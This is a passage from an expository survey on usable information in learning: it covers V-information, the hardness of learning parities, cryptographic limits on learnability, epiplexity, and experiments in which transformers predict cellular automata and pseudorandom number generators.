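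If the claim holds, the experiment separates the two measures cleanly, because the information stays constant with distance while the amount a particular network can use varies. This obstacle is much milder than encryption, since a short program containing the rules of motion could predict a frame nineteen steps ahead almost as easily as the next one. The limit comes from what PixelCNN++ can represent and what it learned from a modest set of videos. The figure of nine frames marks where the ordering breaks down, and the V-information need not be zero beyond that point.

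Text is a second case of usable information at a distance. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) trained and tested language models on text with some features of the distant context removed, and compared how well they predicted the words that followed. Most of the usable information was in content words and in word order within short stretches. Removing other kinds of information had little effect. Keeping only the named people and places, or only the identity of the document, made predictions significantly worse, so the models used distant text for more than its topic.

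English has no deterministic version to serve as a control. The paper leaves open whether its findings reflect the limits of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, or properties of English that would hold even for an observer with unlimited computing power. A better model could find more in the distant text only if the limits of transformers are responsible.

### The choice of family

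V-information depends on the choice of V, and different choices can give very different answers. The inputs to an exclusive-or carry 0 bits of V-information about its output when V is logistic regression, and 1 bit when V is a slightly larger family. Xu and colleagues found that data processed to hide a person's sex or age from one kind of predictor could still reveal it to another.

Usable information also depends on how the data are encoded. Mutual information does not change under any reversible recoding of X, and *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) counts this invariance among the properties that make it a key tool across many fields. Encryption with a fixed key is such a recoding, but it can destroy nearly all the V-information for a family without the key. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses linear predictors to estimate how much text adds to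 a numerical forecast, so it describes its results as information that a linear model can exploit from the given numerical encoding of the text. The same text in another encoding could score differently. The paper accepts this in return for reliability on small samples, where it considers a common nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information unreliable.

Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice of V as an advantage, because methods that approximate mutual information with a neural network also depend on the choice of network, but less explicitly. This is a good answer when there is a particular observer in mind. For example, a researcher who wants to know what a certain type of network can get from a dataset has an obvious choice of V. The answer is less satisfactory for a claim about information that any reasonable observer could use, because that claim would have to hold for many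 choices of V.

Comparing V-information values is safer than relying on a single one. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses the measure to compare models and datasets on one scale. In its tests on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by how their meanings are related, models with higher estimated V-information tended to be more accurate. For labels like these, a larger family of models has at least as much V-information as any smaller family it contains, because both can predict equally well without an input. Testing a large network therefore removes the need to test simpler models separately.

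Even with V fixed, the measure describes the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) imagines two systems that receive a signal that settles a yes-or-no question. The first always answers correctly, and the second is wrong half the time. Relative to a family that contains a perfect predictor, the signal has 1 bit of V-information for both. If the second system's family contained only constant predictions, the signal would have 0 bits for that system. V-information also doesn't count the computation needed to find the best predictor. Finzi and colleagues include that computation in the time limit for their own measures, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity.

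### Why estimates come out too high

The empirical V-information uses the same sample to choose the best predictor and to measure its loss. A flexible family of predictors can fit chance patterns in that sample, which makes X look more useful than it is. For example, if Y is random noise unrelated to the 50 input variables, the true R² is 0, but a linear regression on 200 data points will still produce an R² of about 50/199, or 0.25.

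Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, examined this bias for continuous inputs and discrete labels, and found it even with small families such as shallow neural networks. Their first remedy is to estimate V-information again on data where X and Y are independent. The true value there is zero, so any nonzero estimate is bias. They subtract this bias from the original estimate and call the result VI-Growth.

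For complex families, the subtraction can remove too much. Suppose Y is a fair coin that X fully determines, and V contains networks large enough to memorise the sample. The original estimate is 1 bit, which happens to be correct. The networks can memorise the independent data just as well, so the control also gives 1 bit, and the difference is 0. A simpler family that could learn the true rule but not memorise random labels would give an estimate of 1 bit on the original data and close to 0 on the control.

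Ghosh and Motani therefore build a sequence of increasingly complex families ending with V, calculate VI-Growth for each, and take the largest value. They prove that this estimate is a lower bound on the true V-information and converges better than the uncorrected estimate. In their experiments, it reduced the bias and estimated mutual information and dataset complexity better than leading methods.

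The problem can arise even with careful use. The error bound of Xu and colleagues accounts for it through the Rademacher term, but for a large network that term can exceed the quantity being estimated, and the bound then guarantees very little. Evaluating the predictor on fresh data avoids the upward bias but tends to give an estimate that is too low, because a predictor trained on a limited sample usually performs worse than the best one in V. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty* assumes that the difference between estimated and true V-information is negligible, but warns that this may not hold when the dataset is small.

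In the video experiment, these errors would matter most at large distances, where the V-information is lowest. Ghosh and Motani's analysis covers labels, not images, but their control could easily be adapted by pairing each frame with one from an unrelated video and repeating the estimate. Any V-information estimated for these pairs would be bias.

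## Can a network find every pattern it is able to represent?

A family of predictors can contain a perfect predictor that no feasible training method would find. A network can use a pattern only if an efficient predictor exists, the network can represent it with suitable weights, and training reaches those weights. V-information covers only the first two conditions. Training entirely misses some simple patterns that a network could represent perfectly.

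### Parity with hidden positions

Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label depends on the bits in a secret set of 10 positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those 10 bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called parity, and its smallest case is the exclusive-or of two bits. A learner sees labelled examples and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, so specifying the right set takes 44 bits. A network with one modest hidden layer can represent any of these parities, so the input has 1 bit of V-information about the label for a family of such networks. An observer with unlimited computing power would need no more than 60 examples to find the set. A wrong candidate matches each label with probability 1/2, so the expected number of wrong candidates that match all 60 labels is about 0.000015.

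Parities are hard to learn because the accuracy of a wrong guess does not show how close it is to the right one. Two parities over different sets of positions disagree when the positions in only one of the sets hold an odd number of ones. This happens for exactly half of all inputs, so the two parities are uncorrelated. A candidate with nine of the ten positions right therefore matches the target on 50% of inputs, the same as a candidate with none right.

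### Learning from averages

Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* defined a learner that uses statistical queries instead of individual examples. In each query, the learner chooses a function q of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over all possible examples, accurate to within a tolerance τ. For example, it can learn roughly how often the label equals the third bit of the input. Kearns designed the model to study learning from noisy labels, and nearly every efficient learning method then known could work using only these queries.

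For parities, each query reveals very little. If the labels are +1 and −1, the answer depends on the secret set only through the correlation between the hidden parity and some function g(x). Because the parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with g, and the same answer is acceptable for all the others.

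With a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million examples to achieve, one query can rule out at most a million of the 17 trillion candidates. The learner would need some 17 million queries. A finer tolerance rules out more candidates per query but takes more examples, so the total work stays near the number of candidates. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) states the bound for a parity of k out of n bits as

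T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ),

where T is the number of queries and Ω means "at least a constant times".

The statistical query dimension of a class of functions is, roughly, the largest number of its members that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. For parities of k out of n bits, it equals the size of the whole class. If the secret set can have any size, a string of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities, or about 10³⁰.

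### Why gradients carry almost no signal

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The gradient lists how much a small change to each weight would change the average loss, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that for parities this gradient is nearly the same whichever set is secret.

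Let p(x) be the network's output for its current weights and h(x) the hidden parity, again written as +1 or −1. If the loss is ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient of the average loss is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)].

Only the second term depends on h. It contains the correlations between the hidden parity and the network's sensitivity to each weight. As with statistical queries, the squares of these correlations, added up over all candidate parities, have a fixed limit. The limit is G², a bound on the average squared length of ∇p(x). Averaging over a set H of equally likely candidates gives

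variance of the gradient across candidates ≤ G²/|H|.

For the 17 trillion candidates, the informative part of the gradient is typically at most about G divided by 4 million. A training program estimates the gradient from a sample of m examples, with an error that can be as large as G/√m. It may therefore take around 10¹³ examples to reduce the error to the size of the informative part. The bound holds for any network architecture, so adding layers or neurons doesn't remove the problem.

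Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities with secret sets of any size. Their networks had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as input bits, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the inputs got longer. At about 30 bits, where there are about a billion possible secret sets, the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

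*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a bound on network width from the statistical query dimension for a broad class of learners. Below a certain effective width, noisy gradients can look the same for different targets, so training can't use them to find the right one. For a fixed k above 2, a parity of k bits can be simple to represent, but learning it from noisy gradients can require a polynomially wider network.

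Networks also struggle to learn one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the input bits. The number of candidates doesn't explain this, because there is no secret parity to search for and a programmer could set the weights by hand. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer of a standard type fail to learn any fixed parity above a minimal size when trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations.

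These results don't rule out every use of gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on random inputs. An exact gradient for a single example reveals that example's label, and someone who has the labels can find the parity by other means.

### Gaussian elimination and noise

Ordinary algebra solves the noiseless problem almost at once. Let s be a list of 100 unknown bits, with a 1 at each secret position. Each example then gives one linear equation,

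s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (mod 2).

With 110 random examples, the chance that the equations have a single solution is above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, finds it in about a million elementary steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the contrast by noting that averages can miss constraints in individual samples. Since the data are sufficient and a fast algorithm exists, the obstacle to learning a noiseless parity lies in the training method.

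This shortcut fails when the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sum of m equations is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ᵐ)/2, the same formula as for the noisy relays in the Telephone example. Elimination typically adds up about 50 equations to find each unknown, so each result has only a 50.0007% chance of being correct. Yet each noisy label carries 0.53 bits, so an observer with unlimited computing power could determine the secret from a few hundred examples.

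This problem, called learning parity with noise, closely resembles the learning-with-errors problem behind lattice cryptography, with all arithmetic done modulo 2. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once the input is long enough. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) takes slightly less than exponential time. If the secret set has only k positions, a learner can try every such set in about nᵏ steps, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known method reduces the exponent below a constant fraction of k.

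Cryptographers rely on this difficulty, and some forms of public-key encryption need it to hold at low noise rates. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives new reason to believe it does, by showing that typical cases at those rates are hard if two related problems about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case.

### When an efficient learner would break a cipher

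For some patterns, a secure cipher guarantees that every efficient learner will fail. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved this by turning a hypothetical learner into an attack on public-key encryption:

1. The attacker picks random one-bit messages and encrypts them with the public key, which anyone can do.
2. Each ciphertext, with its message as the label, is a training example. The rule behind the labels is the decryption function, with the private key built in.
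3. The attacker gives these examples to the learner, which returns a predictor.
4. The attacker applies the predictor to an intercepted ciphertext. If it guesses the message noticeably better than chance, the cipher is broken.

If the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can succeed on any class of functions that includes the decryption functions, whether it expresses its predictor as a network, a formula or any other program. For several ciphers, small Boolean formulae can compute decryption if the ciphertext comes with some precomputed values. Threshold circuits of constant depth, which are neural networks with a few layers of on-off units, can do the same. A small network that can decrypt therefore exists, but no efficient procedure can find it from examples.

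The examples in this proof are ciphertexts, and a learner might do better with evenly distributed inputs. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Lower Bounds for Learnability of Boolean Functions on the Uniform Distribution* shows that certain shallow circuits are still hard to learn from such inputs, assuming that a version of the subset-sum problem (finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total) is hard. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which have a short secret key but which no efficient observer can distinguish from a table filled in by coin tosses. As with the two halves of the generator's output, a learner that predicted unseen entries better than chance could be used to tell the function's table from a random one.

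Letting the learner choose its examples doesn't help either. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, shows that Boolean formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits stay hard to predict even when the learner can ask for the label of any input, if problems such as inverting RSA are hard. A large quantum computer would undermine that assumption, but the reduction from learning to code-breaking would still apply to other ciphers with simple enough decryption.

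### Networks do find small parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* successfully trained networks on parities of up to k = 4 secret positions among up to n = 30 bits. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the limit for statistical queries, though the exponent worsened for longer inputs. This is compatible with the failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw at 30 bits, because there are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 positions out of 30, compared with about a billion sets of any size.

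During training, the loss stayed near the level of chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The paper found that the network was making steady progress before the drop that did not show in the loss, rather than searching blindly until it got lucky. This progress occurs because the gradient favours the relevant positions very slightly and repeated steps amplify the difference.

The amount of training needed still rises steeply with k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need about n^(k−1) gradient steps when each step uses new data. For k = 10 positions out of n = 100, that would be 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring constant factors.

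| Pattern | Can a small network represent it? | Does gradient training find it? | Can any efficient method find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 hidden bits out of 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of 500 hidden bits out of 1,000, without noise | Yes | Not in feasible time with standard training | Yes, Gaussian elimination |
| The same parity with 10% of labels wrong | Yes | Not in feasible time | Researchers believe not |
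| Decryption with a hidden key | Yes, for some ciphers | No, if the cipher is secure | No, if the cipher is secure |

### Supervised intermediate steps

A teacher can make large parities easy to learn by showing the intermediate steps. To compute the parity of ten bits, one can combine two of them, combine the result with a third, and so on for nine steps. If the training data include the result of every step, the learner only has to work out which two earlier values produced each result. Each step has at most 5,778 pairs to choose from, compared with 17 trillion possible sets of ten bits.

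Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with pictures of sloping lines. Each input was a group of k pictures, and the label was the parity (even or odd) of the number of lines sloping one way. One network was trained on this label alone, and another was also trained on the slope of each line. As k grew, the network without the extra labels stopped making progress, even though it was trained for 20,000 steps and the other for only 2,500.

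Transformers can learn parities from written intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and then learn to compute them without those steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arranged the calculation as a binary tree. Training starts with every intermediate value visible and then hides one level of the tree at a time, until the model gives the answer in a single pass. They proved that this takes a polynomial number of examples and log₂ k stages, even when k is proportional to n. Without the intermediate values, training with a polynomial number of sufficiently inaccurate gradients produces a predictor almost no better than a constant guess. The proof uses a simplified transformer with a built-in operation for combining two bits, so the model doesn't have to learn multiplication.

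*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer when the steps are removed one at a time. In experiments on related tasks, such as keeping a running total modulo a fixed number, models that had absorbed more of the steps did worse on inputs from a different distribution, so the faster method they had learned was partly a shortcut.

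*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compared kinds of supervision. Small transformers trained to predict the running parity at every position solved the task in 15 of 18 training runs, without writing out any steps. Those trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50% on longer ones. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) shows a similar contrast in theory. Its learning guarantee for the parity of all input bits is much better when the model computes intermediate steps.

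Changing the training inputs can also help. Tsilivis and colleagues relate their method to "positive distribution shift", which means training on an easier distribution to learn a rule that also works on the hard one. Suppose the label is the parity of ten secret bits, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and each input bit is 1 only 10% of the time. The average label is then 0.13 when a secret bit is 0 and −0.13 when it is 1. For any other bit, the average is 0.11 in both cases. About ten thousand examples would be enough to identify all ten secret positions, and the resulting rule also works on evenly distributed inputs.

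This is consistent with the hardness results, because whoever supplies the intermediate values must know the secret positions, and the easier inputs must come with correct labels. But the same transformer may predict a label perfectly or no better than chance, depending on how it was trained, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which information a network will learn to use.

### Counting the size of the model

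Finzi and colleagues argue that a measure of learnable information should take account of the model as well as its predictions. They start from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. This description consists of a program that assigns probabilities to possible data and the code needed to identify the actual data given those probabilities.

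The program P must be able to calculate the probability of any n-bit string, and to generate random strings with those probabilities, within T(n) steps. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Finzi and colleagues then define

- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],
- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|.

Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that stays unpredictable, and epiplexity is the structure that the observer has to store to predict the rest. A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every string. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. High epiplexity requires data with many regularities that no short, fast program captures. A longer time limit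 can never increase the total of the two quantities, but it can change how much of it is entropy and how much is epiplexity.

The definition limits how long the program can run, but not the effort of finding it. Training time still often counts, because the weights of a large network take many bits to write down. A program that repeats the training is often shorter, and the training is then part of its running time. This does not apply when the secret is short. For a million examples of the ten-bit parity, the best program for predicting labels from inputs contains the 44-bit list of positions. By the formal definition, the labels have almost no time-bounded entropy, even if no training method could find that list.

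### Generators and one-way permutations

A pseudorandom generator avoids this exception because its seed is chosen afresh each time, so no fixed program can contain it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if G stretches k random bits into n bits, and no efficient test has an advantage above ε in telling the output from random bits, then for polynomial-time observers

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly(G) ≤ n + c and S_Poly(G) ≤ c + nε,

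where c is a constant. In the two disks in Lisbon and Osaka together, an idealised fast observer would therefore find almost two million bits of randomness and practically no structure.

The lower bound follows from a counting argument. Suppose a fast model could describe the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits. A test could then check whether the model's code for a string was unusually short. At most a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of all n-bit strings can have a code at least m bits shorter than n, so random strings would rarely trigger the test, but the generator's output would. Epiplexity must be low because the uniform distribution describes the output in n + c bits, and if nearly n of those bits are entropy, few remain for the program.

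Other measures of complexity don't give this result. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string, is only about k bits for the generator's output because the program can include the seed. But an observer who has only the string cannot feasibly find that program.

A second theorem concerns the order of prediction. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way permutation. As with the seed and half B, the order matters to polynomial-time observers:

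H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X|Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y|X) + ω(log n),

where ω(log n) stands for a quantity that grows faster than any multiple of log n. If X comes first, it costs n bits and Y is almost free, because the program can compute f. If Y comes first, it also costs n bits, but X is then still hard to predict. If a model needed only c·log₂ n further bits on average to describe X, a random sample from it would equal X with probability at least n⁻ᶜ. That would be often enough to break f.

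The guaranteed gap is small. For n = 1,000, log₂ n is about 10, whereas an observer who could learn nothing about X from Y would face a gap of 1,000 bits. But the theorem does prove that a gap exists. It also implies that no fast probability model that fits the forward direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem, because that would require the model to give the correct probabilities in reverse.

Finzi and colleagues found a milder effect of order in chess records. They trained transformers on games with either the moves or the final board position written first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, though the difference disappeared when little compute was used. Models trained on board-first games were also better at judging which side a position favored.

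It is harder to prove that any data have high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits, but the proof doesn't identify one. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The evidence that text and other natural data have much more epiplexity comes from measurement.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

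Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They estimate how many bits it would take to describe the training, because counting the bits needed to store the weights would usually give far too high a figure.

In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first item of training data using the network's current probabilities. Both then train on that item in the same way, so their networks remain identical, and they repeat this for each subsequent item. In the end the receiver has all the data and the trained network. Encoding item Zᵢ takes log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) bits, where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on Zᵢ.

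To isolate the cost of the network, one subtracts what the same data would cost with the final network P_M:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first billion tokens and then stays level, the estimate is 3 billion bits, or 375 megabytes. The curve stays flat for coin tosses and drops almost immediately for a simple repeating pattern, so both give a small area.

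The full procedure tries different network sizes and amounts of training, and chooses the combination with the shortest two-part description. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. The estimate counts these toward the time limit, even where the formal definition doesn't.

Finzi and colleagues call the subtraction a heuristic for two reasons. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper bounds is not necessarily an upper bound itself. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, which implies that a program of about the estimated length exists, but not that it runs within the time limit. One-way permutations show that this kind of symmetry can fail badly for observers with limited time.

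Another problem is that epiplexity can far exceed the information needed to specify a hidden parity. Suppose a network sees ten million examples of a 4-out-of-30 parity before its loss suddenly drops from 1 bit per label to zero. The area under the loss curve is then ten million bits, although 15 bits are enough to specify the secret positions. If there are many more labels to predict, training still saves more bits than it uses, and the procedure reports all ten million bits as epiplexity. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes epiplexity as the effort a model expends to learn the data, which fits this case better than "the amount of structure learned".

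A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. The sender transmits only the bits needed to select each sample, and few are needed when the student's probabilities are already close to the teacher's. The total number of bits is roughly the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between teacher and student over all training steps. Requential coding gives an explicit description of the student with a known running time, but takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one. Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods ranked their datasets similarly, but warn that this isn't guaranteed for other data.

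With the more rigorous method and equal computing budgets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Researchers have since begun using the loss-curve estimate to choose training data, as in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). This estimate is less suitable as a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives an easily computed signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow.

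## What have trained networks extracted from pseudorandom and chaotic data?

Data generated by a known rule are a good test of what a trained network can extract, because the experimenter can work out how predictable the data are in principle and compare that with what the network achieves. Researchers have run such tests on cellular automata, weak random number generators and simulated chaotic systems. In similar work on the weather, the rule isn't known, so the results are harder to interpret.

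### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight combinations of these three bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with one to nine layers on three of these rules. Each network was given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, one cell at a time, without writing out the steps in between. To avoid atypical starting rows, the researchers first ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row and used the result as the input. They estimated time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for 100 million output cells, or about 1.6 million rows.

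| Rule | A cell's next value | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Learned almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | left ⊕ (own or right) | No progress | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | own ⊕ (left or right) | Slow, continuing progress | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each step flips every value and moves it one place to the right. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the network only has to learn to copy each cell from 48 places to its left.

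Under rule 30, every cell of the final row can depend on every cell of the first. Finzi and colleagues describe the result as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation. That is true of their transformers, but an ordinary program can compute the final row exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. A transformer with a million weights performs about two million operations for each cell it predicts, so the networks had enough arithmetic, but they had at most nine layers in which to carry out 48 successive steps, and they did not learn a shortcut. For an observer who could use any polynomial-time program, the final row would have almost no time-bounded entropy given the first row.

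Rule 54 lies between the two. It produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network that learns how they behave can predict part of the outcome. The loss kept falling as the networks used more computing power.

In a second experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, some networks wrote out intermediate rows before the final one. Writing 2, 4 or 8 rows in total gave no advantage over predicting the final row directly. Writing 16, one for every four steps, was worse at small computing budgets but better above a certain threshold, where the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think the network had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. If so, much of the structure stored by the networks that predicted the final row directly was a substitute for computation they could not carry out.

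A transformer can easily compute a single step of rule 30. Finzi and colleagues wrote a short program for one step of any elementary rule, using only operations that a transformer can perform. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a harder test with rule 30 and four other rules, in which the training data never include the correct output for certain input patterns. A wrong guess for a hidden pattern causes visible errors two or more steps later, and the network has to infer the missing part of the rule from those errors.

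### Running rule 30 backwards

Finzi and colleagues also used rule 30 to test whether the order of prediction matters. They ran it for eight steps on rings of increasing size n. Some transformers predicted the first row and then the last, and others predicted them in reverse order. The pair has a Shannon entropy of n bits in either order, because the first row is random and determines the last. The transformers reached this limit in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

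The paper treats rule 30 as a function that is believed to be one-way, which would make this gap an example of the asymmetry it proves for one-way permutations. However, this particular task has a fast solution. Rearranging the rule gives a cell's left neighbour:

left = new value ⊕ (own or right).

Someone who has the later row can guess the earlier values of two adjacent cells, calculate the next cell to the left, and continue round the ring to the start, where they can check the guess. Two cells allow only four guesses, so a row has at most four possible predecessors. There are then at most 4⁸ = 65,536 possible first rows eight steps back, which a computer can list almost instantly. As with noiseless parity, the gap came from limits on what the transformers could represent or learn, and it is not evidence that rule 30 is one-way.

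The conjecture about rule 30 concerns a harder task, in which the observer sees only the successive values of one cell and has to recover the whole starting row. Stephen Wolfram proposed a cipher based on this in 1985, with the starting row as the key and the values of that cell as the mask for the message. Nobody has proved the cipher secure. Wolfram recalls on the website Wolfram Science that Richard and Carl Feynman were among those who tried and failed to break it in the early years.

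Meier and Staffelbach (1991), in *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*, then found an attack. It assumes that the attacker knows a stretch of the message, and therefore the values of the chosen cell over that time. The weakness is the same one that makes single steps easy to reverse:

1. The attacker guesses the cells to the right of the chosen one in the starting row.
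2. Running the rule forward on these cells, with the known values at their left edge, gives the history of the chosen cell's right neighbour.
3. The rearranged rule then gives the history of the left neighbour, then that of the cell beyond it, and so on until the whole starting row is known.

The attacker therefore has to guess only half of the key. For a 300-bit key this could take up to 2¹⁵⁰ attempts, but many guesses are equivalent. When a cell is 1, its right neighbour has no effect on its next value, so many different right halves produce the same history next to the chosen cell. An attacker who tries the most likely histories first needs far fewer attempts. Meier and Staffelbach broke keys of up to 300 to 500 bits on small computers, and concluded that a secure version would need about 1,000 bits.

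Networks can also learn to guess missing cells if there are only a few. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and removed the first h cells from the input, with h between 0 and 5. Each missing cell adds 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, so no observer can get the average loss for a row below about h bits. The networks reached this limit in every case, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they tried all 2ʰ ways of filling the gap and discarded those that disagreed with the cells they had already seen. The program that generated the data only runs the rule forward and deletes some cells. The network also has to store a search procedure, and its measured epiplexity rose with h.

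### Weak random number generators

A linear congruential generator produces each number from the one before it:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m.

The multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m are fixed. Programmers have used such generators for decades because they are simple and fast, but they were never meant to be secure. With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, and starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

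after which it repeats. The order looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 go 1, 0, 3, 2 and then repeat, and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight numbers. In general, if the modulus is a power of two and the sequence visits every possible value, the kth lowest binary digit repeats every 2ᵏ numbers. Someone who has seen eight numbers of this sequence therefore already knows three of the four binary digits of the ninth.

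Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers learn this regularity from training. They trained networks on sequences with many values of a and c and tested them on new values, so the network had to infer each new generator from the earlier numbers in its sequence. For m = 2,048, a single-layer transformer was enough. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers and at each later power of two, when another binary digit had completed its cycle.

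The network's internal representations of the numbers were grouped by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two. It had in effect recovered the binary digits, even though it received each number as an unrelated symbol. To predict the next number, it relied mainly on one earlier number, whose distance back was the largest power of two that the preceding sequence allowed, and copied the low digits from it. It worked out the high digits from weaker links to other earlier numbers. When the researchers blocked every link except the strongest, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

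A harder version, in which the modulus was also new to the network, required at least three layers. One component in the first layer concentrated on the largest numbers seen so far, which give a rough estimate of the modulus, and others grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by different primes. To test this interpretation, Tao and colleagues replaced the first component's output with its output for a sequence whose modulus was 1,024 instead of 2,048. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

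These methods work, but they need far more data than algebra does. In the example above, the first three numbers are 1, 8 and 11, so 7a ≡ 3 (mod 16), which gives a = 5 and c = 8 − 5 = 3. Three numbers are enough for any full-length sequence whose modulus is a known power of two. The transformers needed a number of examples that grew roughly as m^(1/4), where m is the modulus, so a 32-bit modulus required 16 times as many as a 16-bit one. The architecture does not force this inefficiency. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a single-layer transformer can represent a linear congruential generator exactly, and that transformers can also represent the Mersenne Twister, a more complicated, widely used generator.

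Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict. They run the same recurrence on a hidden state, but then combine, shift or rotate its bits and output only some of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks of up to about 50 million weights on as many as 5 billion tokens from such generators. With a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs, networks trained on one type of generator predicted the next output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. A network trained on several types at once passed 90% accuracy on all of them after 512 outputs.

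| Generator | Largest modulus learned | Numbers the network must see first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, familiar modulus | 2³² | Grows as about m^(1/4) |
| Linear, new modulus | 2¹⁶ | Grows as m^0.24 to m^0.33 |
| Permuted | 2²² | About ½√m |

The networks also worked when each output was very short. In one test, a linear generator with a 16-bit state output only the highest bit of each number. After 255 of these bits, the network predicted the next one with 95% accuracy. The multiplier, increment and starting state together contain 45 bits of information, so an observer with unlimited computing power might need only about 45 outputs.

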